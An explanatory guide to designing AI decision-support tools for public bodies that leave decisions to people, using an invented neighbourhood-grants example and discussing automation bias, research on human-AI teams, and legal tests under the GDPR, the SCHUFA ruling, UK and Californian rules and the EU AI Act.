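# Designing decision-support tools that leave public decisions to people

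## What separates supporting a decision from making it

In Australia, an algorithm sets the level of ongoing home-care funding an older person will get. An official then signs the decision, but under My Aged Care's *Assessor Portal User Guide 10* (2026), the official may not raise or lower that level.

Public bodies in many countries now use software, much of it built on AI, to summarise files, score people, rank bids, draft letters and recommend what to do. They usually say that a person makes the final decision. Whether that is true depends on what the person can see, has time to consider and has the power to change. Officials, vendors and lawyers use "support" and "decision" loosely, so a designer who wants to leave the decision to a person first needs to define a few terms.

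In an invented example, a city has 400 applications for neighbourhood grants and money for 60. A panel of nine residents chooses which to fund. Spending ten minutes on each application would take each panellist about 67 hours, so the city council, which runs the programme, buys an AI tool to help. One application is from a lunch club that feeds forty people every Sunday and wants a new cooker.

### The terms

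A decision settles a question to which the rules allow more than one answer, and it changes what somebody gets, owes or may do. Choosing 60 applications out of 400 is a decision, and so is setting the deadline, but checking whether an application arrived on time usually is not. The decision-maker is the person or body with the authority to settle the question and the duty to answer for the result, which in the city is the panel. Software cannot take this role, however good its output, because a refused applicant cannot hold it to account.

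A tool supports a decision when it informs a decision-maker who can, and in practice does, reach their own judgement. It substitutes for the decision-maker when its output in effect settles the outcome, whoever signs it. The difference depends on how people use the tool, so the product's specification cannot show whether it supports or substitutes. The same ranking software can support a panel that reads the applications and substitute for one that meets for a single three-hour evening, which leaves 27 seconds per application. Agreement with the tool does not prove substitution, because a panel that reads every application may arrive at the tool's own list of 60. The tool has substituted for the panel if the panel adopts that list because nobody had time to read the applications.

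Decision-support tools produce reports, scores and recommendations. A report describes the case or the evidence without grading it or recommending an action. For a grant application, it might record that a lunch club feeds forty people and wants a cooker. A score grades or ranks the case, for example 61 out of 100. A recommendation names the action to take, such as "decline". Real outputs often fit more than one of these types. If a list ranks applicants by score and has a line drawn under the sixtieth name, anyone short of time will read it as a recommendation to fund the first sixty.

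An override is a decision that departs from the tool's score or recommendation, so a panel cannot override a report that contains neither. If a summary leaves out the one fact that would have persuaded the panel to fund a lunch club's cooker, the panel has nothing to disagree with, and counting overrides will not reveal the omission.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it fails to flag. In *Human supervision, hybrid decisions*, an article for the research lab of the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) also describes the opposite habit of rejecting the machine's suggestions on principle, and notes that adding a person can make results worse as well as better. Since people do not always decide more accurately, the case for leaving public decisions to them rests more on having somebody who can weigh what the tool leaves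 out and who must answer for the result.

### Four stages at which a tool can settle the outcome

Engineers used to rate automation on a single scale. An influential one by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank had ten levels, from no help from the computer to the computer acting alone. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, instead split the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each function can be automated to a low or high degree, so describing how automated a service is requires a level for each.

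Parasuraman and colleagues also stressed that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. A panellist who receives summaries checks or trusts them instead of reading the applications, and so makes different mistakes.

"A human makes the final decision" describes only the third function, selecting an action. It can be true even when the tool determines the outcome through one of the other functions.

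Software that only gathers applications can still, in effect, reject one. If the lunch club sends its budget as a photograph that the intake software cannot read, the software files the application as incomplete. If nobody opens the incomplete applications, the nine residents vote freely on the other 399 but never consider the lunch club's.

Analysis offers more room for this, and the effect is harder to see. The panel wants to fund projects that do the neighbourhood good. Nobody can compute that directly, so the developer uses the number of people reached per unit of money. A street festival then ranks above the lunch club before any panellist has compared them. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that authority often begins before any final decision, when a system turns need into a predicted cost or merit into a score. The choice of measure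 looks technical, and the person who made it may be an analyst whom nobody appointed to judge neighbourhood projects.

At the selection stage a person makes the choice, but the tool may influence it. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a British police example in its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). In 2017 Durham Constabulary began using the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias. That may be right, but frequent agreement is weak evidence on its own, since experienced officers might have sorted many of the same suspects the same way without the tool. The example shows more clearly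 that a risk score works as a recommendation once officers treat a risk level as pointing to a charge or to a rehabilitation programme.

The last stage, carrying out the panel's wishes after it has met, can change the outcome even though it looks like clerical work. Suppose the award software sends letters on Friday to the 60 applicants the tool recommended, unless the panel enters objections by Thursday. A panel that runs out of time has approved all 60. Or suppose the panel votes to give the lunch club half of what it asked for, but the payment system accepts only full amounts, so a clerk with a deadline records a refusal.

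### Who signs, and whose judgement fixes the result

The person who signs a decision has formal authority over it, but may not have effective authority, which belongs to whoever's judgement determines the result. A rough test of whether the signatory has both is to ask if the result would have changed had they thought differently about the case.

Where the outcome would not have changed, the reason may be a rule, as with the Australian algorithm, or a lack of authority. In 2020 the British exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the EDPS points out that the group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm.

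Softer pressures can also discourage people who have the power to override a tool from using it. The EDPS observes that operators may decline to override because they fear the consequences if the system later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge a calculation they cannot follow. A panellist who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong is also more exposed than one who wrongly followed it, because she cannot point to its recommendation in her defence.

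Where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS proposes a presumption of automation, under which the body deploying the system treats it as if it were operating by itself and designs the oversight accordingly. The proposal is design advice and makes no claim about what the law requires. It is a sensible default because it puts the burden of proof on the body that says a person is in charge.

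When the person who signs a decision loses effective authority over it, much of that authority goes to the people who chose the software and told its makers what to aim for. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish a strategic decision-maker, such as a government, who introduces the tool to serve a public goal, from a practical decision-maker, such as an adviser in a job centre, who uses it on cases. In their job-centre example, an algorithm predicts a person's chance of finding work from facts like age and care duties, then recommends a measure such as a training course. The adviser decides what the person gets, and may draw on things the algorithm never received, whether useful knowledge or prejudice.

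Their formal model shows where the strategic decision-maker's values enter. That decision-maker picks the algorithm *A* with the highest value of

$$F(A) = g(A) + \sum_{m=1}^{l} w_m\,\rho_m(A)$$

Here *g* is the main objective, such as getting people into work. Each *ρ* is a statistic about society that the decision-maker also cares about, like the change in unemployment among women, and each weight *w* sets how much that statistic counts. The weights are political choices, made once and then applied to everyone.

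Tschiatschek and colleagues also argue that the person in the loop, whom most people see as a corrective, can defeat the purpose of the system. If practical decision-makers are free to do as they like, the strategic decision-maker cannot control which values the system serves. Even if practical decision-makers may change only a small fraction of the recommendations, the strategic decision-maker can in some cases choose the wrong algorithm by ignoring what they will do. In an experiment on a standard machine-learning dataset, a limited number of changes had a large effect.

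The grants programme shows how that can happen. Suppose the council lets the panel change 5% of the tool's 400 recommendations, or 20. Funding one application that the tool would decline means dropping one that it would fund, so the panel can make ten swaps, which replace a sixth of the 60 awards. When most applications must be declined, changing a small share of the recommendations can replace a much larger share of the awards.

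Whether the panel's freedom is a safeguard or a nuisance depends on whether one sides with the panel or the council. A council that wants money to reach the poorest districts has reason to worry about nine residents with favourite projects, while the residents have reason to worry about a formula they never saw. The two bodies can divide the questions openly, so that the council is responsible for the goals and the weights and the panel is responsible for the cases.

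That division still leaves out the applicants. Ji objects that research on human oversight centres on the professional who uses the system, although the person being judged also needs a chance to understand and question the judgement. If neither the council nor the panel can explain the result to the lunch club, it matters little to the club which of them determined it.

### Five tools for the same grants programme

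"An AI tool to help the panel" could mean very different products. The council might buy any of these five.

| Version | What the tool does | Furthest stage it reaches | What it leaves to the panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts | Groups the 400 applications by theme and district, and sets aside incomplete ones | Gathering | Reading the applications and choosing 60 |
| Summarises | Writes half a page on each application | Analysis | Choosing 60, from the summaries or the full texts |
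| Scores | Gives each application a mark out of 100 and lists them in order | Analysis | Deciding how far to trust the marks, and choosing 60 |
| Recommends | Marks 60 applications "fund" and 340 "decline" | Selection | Accepting or overriding each recommendation |
| Awards | Picks 60, sends the letters and makes the payments | Carrying out | Hearing complaints afterwards |

The sorting and summarising versions produce reports, as defined above. The awarding version is designed to substitute for the residents' decision. A city might still want it, perhaps for very small grants under a published formula, which would at least treat similar cases the same way. The city should then say that a formula, not residents, awards the grants.

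The other four could each end up as support or as substitution. At a minute each, a panellist can read 400 summaries in under seven hours, instead of spending 67 on the full texts. That saving is the reason to buy the tool, but it is also why few panellists will go back to the full texts. With the scoring version, a panel that starts at the top of the list and stops at the hundredth name has let the tool reject 300 of the 400 applications before the panel makes any choices. With the recommending version, a panel that has read widely and argues over the borderline cases may keep more of the decision, even though the tool's output is closer to a decision.

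The table is ordered from early stages to late ones, not from harmless to dangerous. An error at an early stage can matter more than one at a late stage. For example, a sorting tool that loses an application affects the applicant more than a recommendation that the panel rejects.

To design a tool that leaves the choice with the panel, designers first settle which questions people must answer themselves and find the legal test that applies. They then choose what the tool shows, arrange the work so that people can disagree with the tool, and set up a record of who decided what. Finally, they measure how much the tool changes decisions, before launch and again once the panel is using it.

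## Settling which questions people must decide

Before choosing a tool, the council should list every judgement that goes into awarding a grant and mark the ones it will leave to people. Choosing 60 of the 400 applications is only the last of these judgements. Somebody has to decide what counts as a neighbourhood project, how much a late finish matters, and whether the panel may attach conditions to an award. For each application, somebody also has to judge whether the budget adds up, whether the group can carry out its project, and whether that project deserves the money more than the others do.

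### Choices made before any application arrives

Whoever configures the software makes many of these judgements early, by choosing the outcome to predict, the weights, the cut-off and the options on the form.

Suppose the developer offers to predict which projects will finish on time. The council has years of completion dates to train a model on, but no record of whom past projects served. Groups with paid staff finish on time more often than volunteers do, and volunteers run most of the projects for people with the least. Take four applications, with money for two:

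| Application | Predicted chance of finishing on time (%) | Serves those with least (out of 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Street festival | 95 | 20 |
| Tennis court resurfacing | 90 | 10 |
| Lunch club's cooker | 60 | 90 |
| Sewing class for refugees | 50 | 95 |

Ranking projects by punctuality alone selects the festival and the tennis court, while ranking them by need selects the sewing class and the lunch club. If the council cares about both, it has to decide how much weight to give each. For the same four projects, equal weights fund the lunch club and the sewing class, a 65% weight on punctuality funds the lunch club and the festival, and an 80% weight funds the festival and the tennis court. A developer who sets the weight at 65% because it "works well" has therefore, in effect, rejected the sewing class.

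Setting a cut-off involves a similar choice. If the council sets aside, unread, every application with less than a 50% chance of finishing on time, all four still reach the panel. If it raises the cut-off to 70%, the panel has less to read and fewer late projects to explain, but it never sees the lunch club's application. A model can estimate how many sound projects each cut-off would exclude, but the council has to decide how many of them it would give up to avoid one late finish.

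The options on the form also limit what the panel can decide. If the form offers only "fund" and "decline", the panel cannot fund the cooker on condition that the club finds a qualified fitter. Talbert (2026), in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules*, describes how US Immigration and Customs Enforcement reconfigured its risk-classification software, without a formal rule change, so that the software could no longer recommend "release". One study estimated that this cut releases by half.

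### How eCAT's screens shape a disability decision

Software can influence a decision even when it leaves every outcome available. The US Social Security Administration pays benefits to people who cannot work because of a disability, and examiners in state offices decide the initial claims. In 2009 the agency began a national roll-out of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT, which is more like an elaborate form than a predictor. Its screens take the examiner through five questions that the regulations set: whether the claimant is working, whether the impairment is severe, whether it matches a listed condition, whether the claimant could do their old job, and whether they could do any other. eCAT uses the answers to produce a Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision.

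Talbert is concerned about what that explanation leaves out. The software sets the order in which examiners consider evidence and the choices they see at each step. If the screens don't include a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation won't either, and a court reviewing the file cannot tell whether the examiner rejected that reasoning or never had the option to use it. The claimant cannot contest the omission either.

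Talbert's example is weaker than it first appears. In version 9.0 of the software, the agency stopped examiners from using one medical-vocational rule, number 204.00, to direct a finding. (These rules combine what a claimant can still physically do with age, education and work history.) But the Social Security Administration (2024) tells examiners in its manual that this rule "never directs a determination" and serves only as a framework. On that reading, the software blocked a mistake. The same mechanism could also block a lawful argument, and only someone who compared the screens with the rulebook would notice.

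Evidence on outcomes is suggestive at best. The SSA Office of the Inspector General sampled 500 claims from 2010 for *The Effects of the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool* (2011). Examiners allowed 39.1% of the claims they processed with eCAT and 50.0% of the others. Claimants in the two groups were of similar age, but claims were not randomly assigned to eCAT, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly ten points in samples this small. The Inspector General did not assess which decisions were correct.

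In a separate sample of appeals, hearing offices allowed 73.4% of claims where the first examiner had used eCAT and 65.1% where the examiner had not. The difference could mean that eCAT led examiners to refuse too many people, but it could equally mean that eCAT's fuller explanations helped judges recognise good claims.

The screens also helped examiners avoid omissions. The Inspector General found 11 instances in the first sample where an examiner had failed to address a required issue, all in claims processed without eCAT. Most of the judges and legal advisers who replied to a survey thought the new explanations were an improvement, at least in part, but one complained that the "cookie-cutter approach" made it too easy to give quick answers without much comment.

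The Social Security Administration has since moved this work towards a newer case-processing system. Its *Documenting the Rationale in Adult Initial Claims* (2026) requires an examiner to choose one of four listed determinations, but it also requires a written analysis of the evidence and forbids stock phrases in the evaluation of symptoms. A grants form could likewise offer fixed choices where the rules are fixed and leave a blank space where the panel has to judge.

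### Why keep people as decision-makers

A refused applicant cannot hold software to account, so a public body needs a responsible person, but that person does not have to judge every case. For example, a council could publish a formula and answer for its results.

Legitimacy comes closer to requiring a panel. The city asked nine residents to choose because it wanted residents' priorities to count, and a formula would not express those priorities even if it picked better projects. Separate panels also keep choices varied. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) warn in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that if many people consult similar systems, their decisions will be correlated. If twenty cities bought the same ranking tool, a kind of project that it underrates would lose in all twenty, whereas twenty panels would probably disagree about it.

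Unusual cases are another reason to leave a decision to people, because a model applies patterns it learned earlier and its designer cannot foresee everything. For example, the lunch club may have finished its last project six months late because its hall flooded. A panellist who reads about the flood can discount the delay, but a model that receives only the completion date cannot.

The applicant has a claim to be heard however accurate the tool is. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found it dehumanising to be evaluated by an algorithm. A hearing means little unless the listener can change the result, so this argument supports giving the listener real power over the case, or at least over an appeal.

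### The case against, and what experiments show

A panellist who has the discretion to make allowances for a flood can also use it to favour a friend. Green says that judges, social workers and other officials who apply policy to individuals face conflicting demands to treat everyone alike and to respond to each person's circumstances. He cites studies in which algorithms made policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants did. He also cites evidence that US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

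One might hope that a person and a tool together would beat either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this with a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. They registered their plan in advance, searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined, and together they yielded 370 comparisons. To put different tasks on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' *g*:

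$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{combined}}-\bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

The numerator is the difference in average performance, *s* is the typical spread between participants, and *J* is a small correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means the combination did better by half a standard deviation.

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

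The average hides large differences. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (−0.54). One team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy on different tasks, show both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
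| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves over the machine. They did not test that explanation directly.

Results also depended on the type of task. Combinations performed worse when participants chose from fixed options, as a grants panel does (−0.27). When participants created something, such as a text or an image, the estimate was a gain (0.19), but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as public bodies usually promise.

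Newer work qualifies these results without overturning them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappears when the analysis covers only studies from 2022–23. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the loss again with generative AI. Across 420 papers, almost all different from those analysed earlier, combinations of people and AI again beat people alone (0.53) and fell short of the better of the two alone (−0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the shortfall, because few experiments measured the AI on its own. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with small human checks.

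In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) interpret the original 74 studies more hopefully. In only ten of them did any participants find out whether their answers had been right, so most people had no chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Where participants saw the AI's explanations but no outcomes, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). Where participants saw both, the combinations tended to do better (0.30), though that estimate comes from 24 comparisons and the true effect could be zero. No study varied the feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. A grants panel would also get poor feedback, because it learns only a year later which funded projects finished and never learns what the 340 unfunded projects would have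 done.

All these experiments needed a measure of good performance. Such a measure exists for judging whether a hotel review is fake or predicting whether a project will finish on time, but not for deciding whether a cooker matters more than a festival. The findings therefore give no reason to let a model decide that question. They do give a reason not to let panellists adjust a prediction on a hunch when the tool predicts better than they do. This will apply to more predictions as models improve.

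The findings also suggest dividing the work between the person and the tool instead of having the person repeat what the tool has done. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and AI handled different parts of a task had better results. The evidence is limited because this is only an association, and just three of the 2024 experiments had set such a division in advance.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

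Many governments have responded to the risks of algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Green examined 41 policy documents that require this oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven ask for oversight that is "meaningful". He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which they mostly cannot. People follow wrong advice and reject good advice, explanations can increase their trust in mistaken recommendations, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

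Green also argues, more originally, that oversight rules make bad tools easier to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because the score is useful only if it improves sentencing, which requires changing some sentences.

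Human oversight can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation by the officers, who had made the final decision. But he and the vendors had chosen the system, and he had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

Green would make the agency justify the tool before anyone uses it. The agency would write a report showing that the tool crosses no ethical red line, that it is reliable enough for the stakes, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If the agency plans to rely on human oversight, it would have to show in experiments that people can provide that oversight, eventually testing the officials who will do the work. The public or an elected body would then review the report and could reject the tool.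 Green's model for a city is an ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Later writers tend to accept the warning and ask what would make oversight work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats human involvement as worthwhile only where it improves something. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) agrees that merely having overseers can create an illusion of control. It calls for defined roles and ways to evaluate how well oversight works, but concedes that compliance is hard to test.

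One response from research on policing is more pessimistic. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) argues that oversight can work for a narrow tool, because an officer can check whether a single score makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the analysis, so an officer who checks it properly loses the time it was meant to save. The grants panel would face the same problem with summaries.

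Much of Green's evidence measures how well people predict, but a judge who departs from a risk score may be weighing something other than risk. Such departures are harder to defend when they disadvantage Black defendants more. Human oversight can also help, as in an evaluation Green cites of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Institutional review can fail too, if councillors approve a long report they have not read. Still, the proposal puts questions about goals and weights to people with the authority to answer them, which a rule about who signs the final decision does not.

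### Dividing questions of fact, prediction and value

One way to sort the list of judgements is to ask, for each one, what would settle a disagreement between two panellists. If they could settle it by checking a document or visiting the site, the judgement is a question of fact. If they would have to wait and see, it is a prediction. If they might still disagree after learning every fact and seeing what happens, it is a question of value, and people should decide it.

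| Question | Kind | Who answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the budget add up? | Fact | The tool, with a clerk checking before it excludes anyone |
| Does the club feed forty people? | Fact | The tool, from the application, with the club free to correct it |
| Will the project finish on time? | Prediction | The tool, if tests show that it predicts better than the panel; otherwise the panel |
| How much does punctuality count against need? | Value, for all applications | The council, in public, before applications open |
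| Does this project deserve the money more than that one? | Value, in a particular case | The panel |

A panellist may still depart from a prediction when she knows something relevant that the tool did not receive, such as the flood. She should name that fact so others can check it. If she thinks lateness matters less than the council does, she disagrees about a weight and should raise that with the council instead of quietly adjusting the forecast.

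Many questions combine a prediction with a value judgment. "Is the lunch club too risky?" depends on the chance that it finishes late and on how much lateness the city will accept in return for forty meals every Sunday. The tool can estimate the chance, and people should decide how much lateness to accept. Where nobody can separate the prediction from the value judgment, people should decide the whole question, and the tool should help only if tests show that it improves their decisions.

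The council should approve the sorted list itself. A developer who files the weights under "technical settings" has already decided who sets them.

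## Finding the legal test the tool has to meet

After deciding which judgements to leave to people, a public body must find out which laws govern the tool that helps them. Laws differ on when a tool is making a decision rather than supporting one. Some apply only if no person took a real part in the decision. Others apply if the tool's output carried enough weight in the decision, or if the developer built the tool for a sensitive purpose. A tool can therefore fall outside one law but be subject to many requirements under another, even in the same country.

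Most of these laws protect individuals, but many applicants to the neighbourhood grants programme are clubs, so a second invented example, a benefits office, is better for comparing the laws. Its caseworkers decide claims for sickness benefit with the help of a tool that comes in three versions. The first cites the legal provisions and guidelines that apply to that kind of claim. The second scores each claim from 0 to 100 for how likely the claimant is to qualify. The third recommends "grant" or "refuse".

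### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article covers any automated processing of personal data, so it applies to a simple formula that refuses a claim as well as to a language model that does so.

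The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. A benefits office has no contract with its claimants, and their consent means little when they need the money, so in practice the office needs a law that authorises the decisions.

In guidelines they revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that human involvement counts only if the reviewer considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would let an office escape Article 22 by having a caseworker click "approve".

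The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), then extended Article 22 to the companies that supply scores. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, named only as OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its weighting secret, and said that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment.

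The court considered three conditions. First, there must be a decision, and the court held that this term is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing, as SCHUFA's score did. Third, it must have a significant effect. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases. When the recipient "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

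The CJEU asked whether the score was produced automatically, not whether the lender used it automatically, so a loan officer's signature on the refusal does not help the agency. The court reasoned that if the score counted only as preparation for the lender's decision, the agency would not have to explain its method to the applicant, and the lender could not explain it because it generally does not know the method.

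In 2025 Austria's data protection authority applied the judgment to an energy contract. A man had applied online for electricity and gas. Within a minute he received one email welcoming him as a customer and another rejecting him because of his credit rating. The Datenschutzbehörde (2025) concluded that nobody could have checked the file, made a decision and written the message in that time. The supplier's software had fetched a score from a credit agency, KSV1870, and apparently rejected anyone who scored 400 or more.

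KSV1870 argued, as SCHUFA had, that it gave only a recommendation. The Datenschutzbehörde found that the score was a decisive criterion, if not the only one, so KSV1870 had made an automated decision. KSV1870 had no contract with the man, no law authorised the decision, and he had not consented. The authority therefore barred it from calculating scores about him for automated decisions unless he consents. KSV1870 also pointed out that it had produced the score before the SCHUFA judgment, but the judgment still applied because the court's reading of a law applies from the day the law took effect. A future judgment could likewise apply to decisions an office has already made with a scoring tool it bought years ago.

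The authority found that the supplier, which had turned the man away, had also made an automated decision, but accepted that the decision was necessary for entering into a contract. The supplier received at least 6,000 applications a month. Checking each by hand for half an hour would take 3,000 hours, or about 18 full-time staff. At the same rate, the city's 400 grant applications would take 200 hours, so a council would find it much harder to argue that it had no alternative.

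PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that an Austrian court has taken a similar view of scores on which others substantially rely. But the SCHUFA and KSV1870 rulings do not establish how much reliance is too much. In the SCHUFA case, low scores almost always led to refusal, and in the KSV1870 case, no person was involved in the supplier's process.

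A benefits office is likely to fall somewhere in between. Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims score below 40 and caseworkers refuse 196 of them, while they grant 560 of the other 800. If a score below 40 means "refuse" and anything higher means "grant", caseworkers agreed with the tool on 756 claims, or about 76%. Claimants with low scores had only a 2% chance of success, which puts them close to the position of SCHUFA's loan applicants, even though the overall agreement rate looks like independent judgement. Those 196 claims may have been hopeless anyway, so the office would need to show what its caseworkers added to the review of low-scoring claims.

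### What counts as human involvement in the UK and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after Brexit but has rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying that test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can make regulations specifying what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

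The act also relaxed the rule from February 2026. An organisation may now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells people about them and lets them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A sickness benefit tool would use such data, so the British office would still need to know whether its caseworkers' involvement is meaningful.

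The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already described such involvement in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers should not apply the system's recommendation routinely. They should weigh it up, consider all the input data and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. A caseworker who sees only the score does not fit that description, even if she is allowed to overrule the system.

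California's privacy regulations cover technology that a business uses to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". They define "substantially replace" as using the output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a person's decision, but the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped that part. Businesses already using such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

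Under the Californian wording, a caseworker who meets those conditions counts as involved even if she always follows the tool. The test in the SCHUFA judgment depends on what happens to people with low scores, so her involvement might not be enough in Germany. The Californian conditions are easier to design for and audit, but meeting them is weaker evidence that the caseworker made her own judgement.

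The privacy regulations do not apply to public agencies. A separate 2023 California law requires the state to keep an inventory of high-risk systems that "assist or replace" officials' discretionary decisions, so a scoring tool can belong in the inventory even if officials review its scores carefully.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

The EU's AI Act classifies a tool by its intended purpose. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III span eight areas and include evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public benefits. High-risk tools are legal, but their makers and users have to meet requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. The act covers only AI, so it may not apply to a calculator that follows rules written entirely by people, even though the calculator's decisions may fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

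Promising that a caseworker will make the decision does not change the tool's classification. Paragraph 70 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (19 May 2026) explains that human involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose. The act requires human oversight of high-risk tools, so it would make little sense for that oversight to take them out of the high-risk class.

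Article 6(3) exempts some tools built for a listed use, because they do not "materially influence" the outcome. Under the draft, this means the tool has no effect on the substance of a decision, and therefore none on its outcome. A tool qualifies for the exemption if it meets any one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants authorities to read narrowly.

One exemption covers narrow procedural tasks. For a visa office, the draft would allow software that scans documents, files them in fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. The exemption doesn't apply if the software ranks the documents, hides some of them or labels them "useful" and "less useful", because each of these involves a judgement about the case. Software that spots incomplete forms can also qualify if its purpose is to send them back to the applicant. The intake software files the lunch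 club's application as incomplete, where nobody opens it, rather than sending it back.

A tool may also improve the result of work a person has already finished. It can flag contradictions in a caseworker's written decision or link her conclusions to the evidence. If it proposes a substantially different answer, or changes what the claimant is entitled to, the exemption no longer applies.

Another exemption covers tools that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them. An office could use one to check whether one team refuses far more claims than the others. Officials must have finished their assessments first, and the tool must not replace or influence those assessments without proper human review. The tool also may not infer criteria from old decisions and use them to propose a new assessment.

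Vendors of decision-support tools are likely to rely most on the last exemption, which covers preparatory tasks. The draft's example resembles the first version of the benefits tool, which gives the caseworker references to the relevant provisions and guidelines without analysing the claim. Paragraph 108 excludes from the exemption any tool that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case, because that output plays a decisive role.

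Whether a tool is exempt or high-risk can depend on how somebody phrases a question. The European Commission exempts a chatbot that tells a caseworker a claimant's age, but treats one that answers legal questions about the claimant's eligibility as high-risk. Many general-purpose chatbots will do both in the same conversation. An office that wants the exemption would have to restrict the tool to general references and check that staff can't prompt it to do more.

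The draft's treatment of summaries is harder to defend. It exempts a tool that summarises medical reports for a caseworker deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Paragraph 71 allows human involvement to count in this limited way, as evidence that a task is only procedural or preparatory. But the exemption relies on the caseworker reading the reports, which summaries discourage, and a summary that omits a decisive test result affects the substance of the decision.

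Two further rules close loopholes. A tool for a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, so a score that uses a claimant's health and finances to predict whether she will commit fraud can't be exempt. If several modules together materially influence a decision, the draft treats them as one system, so a vendor can't avoid high-risk status by splitting a system that decides claims into a document sorter, a search tool and a drafting tool that are each harmless alone.

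The provider judges for itself whether an exemption applies. It has to document its reasoning before the tool goes on the market and register the tool in an EU database. The draft encourages buyers to check that entry. If the provider has misclassified the tool to avoid the rules, the authorities can impose penalties.

The consultation on the guidelines closed in July, but Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note dated 20 November, reports that the Commission had not yet adopted a final version. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which sets out the general principles, acknowledges that only the CJEU can interpret the act authoritatively.

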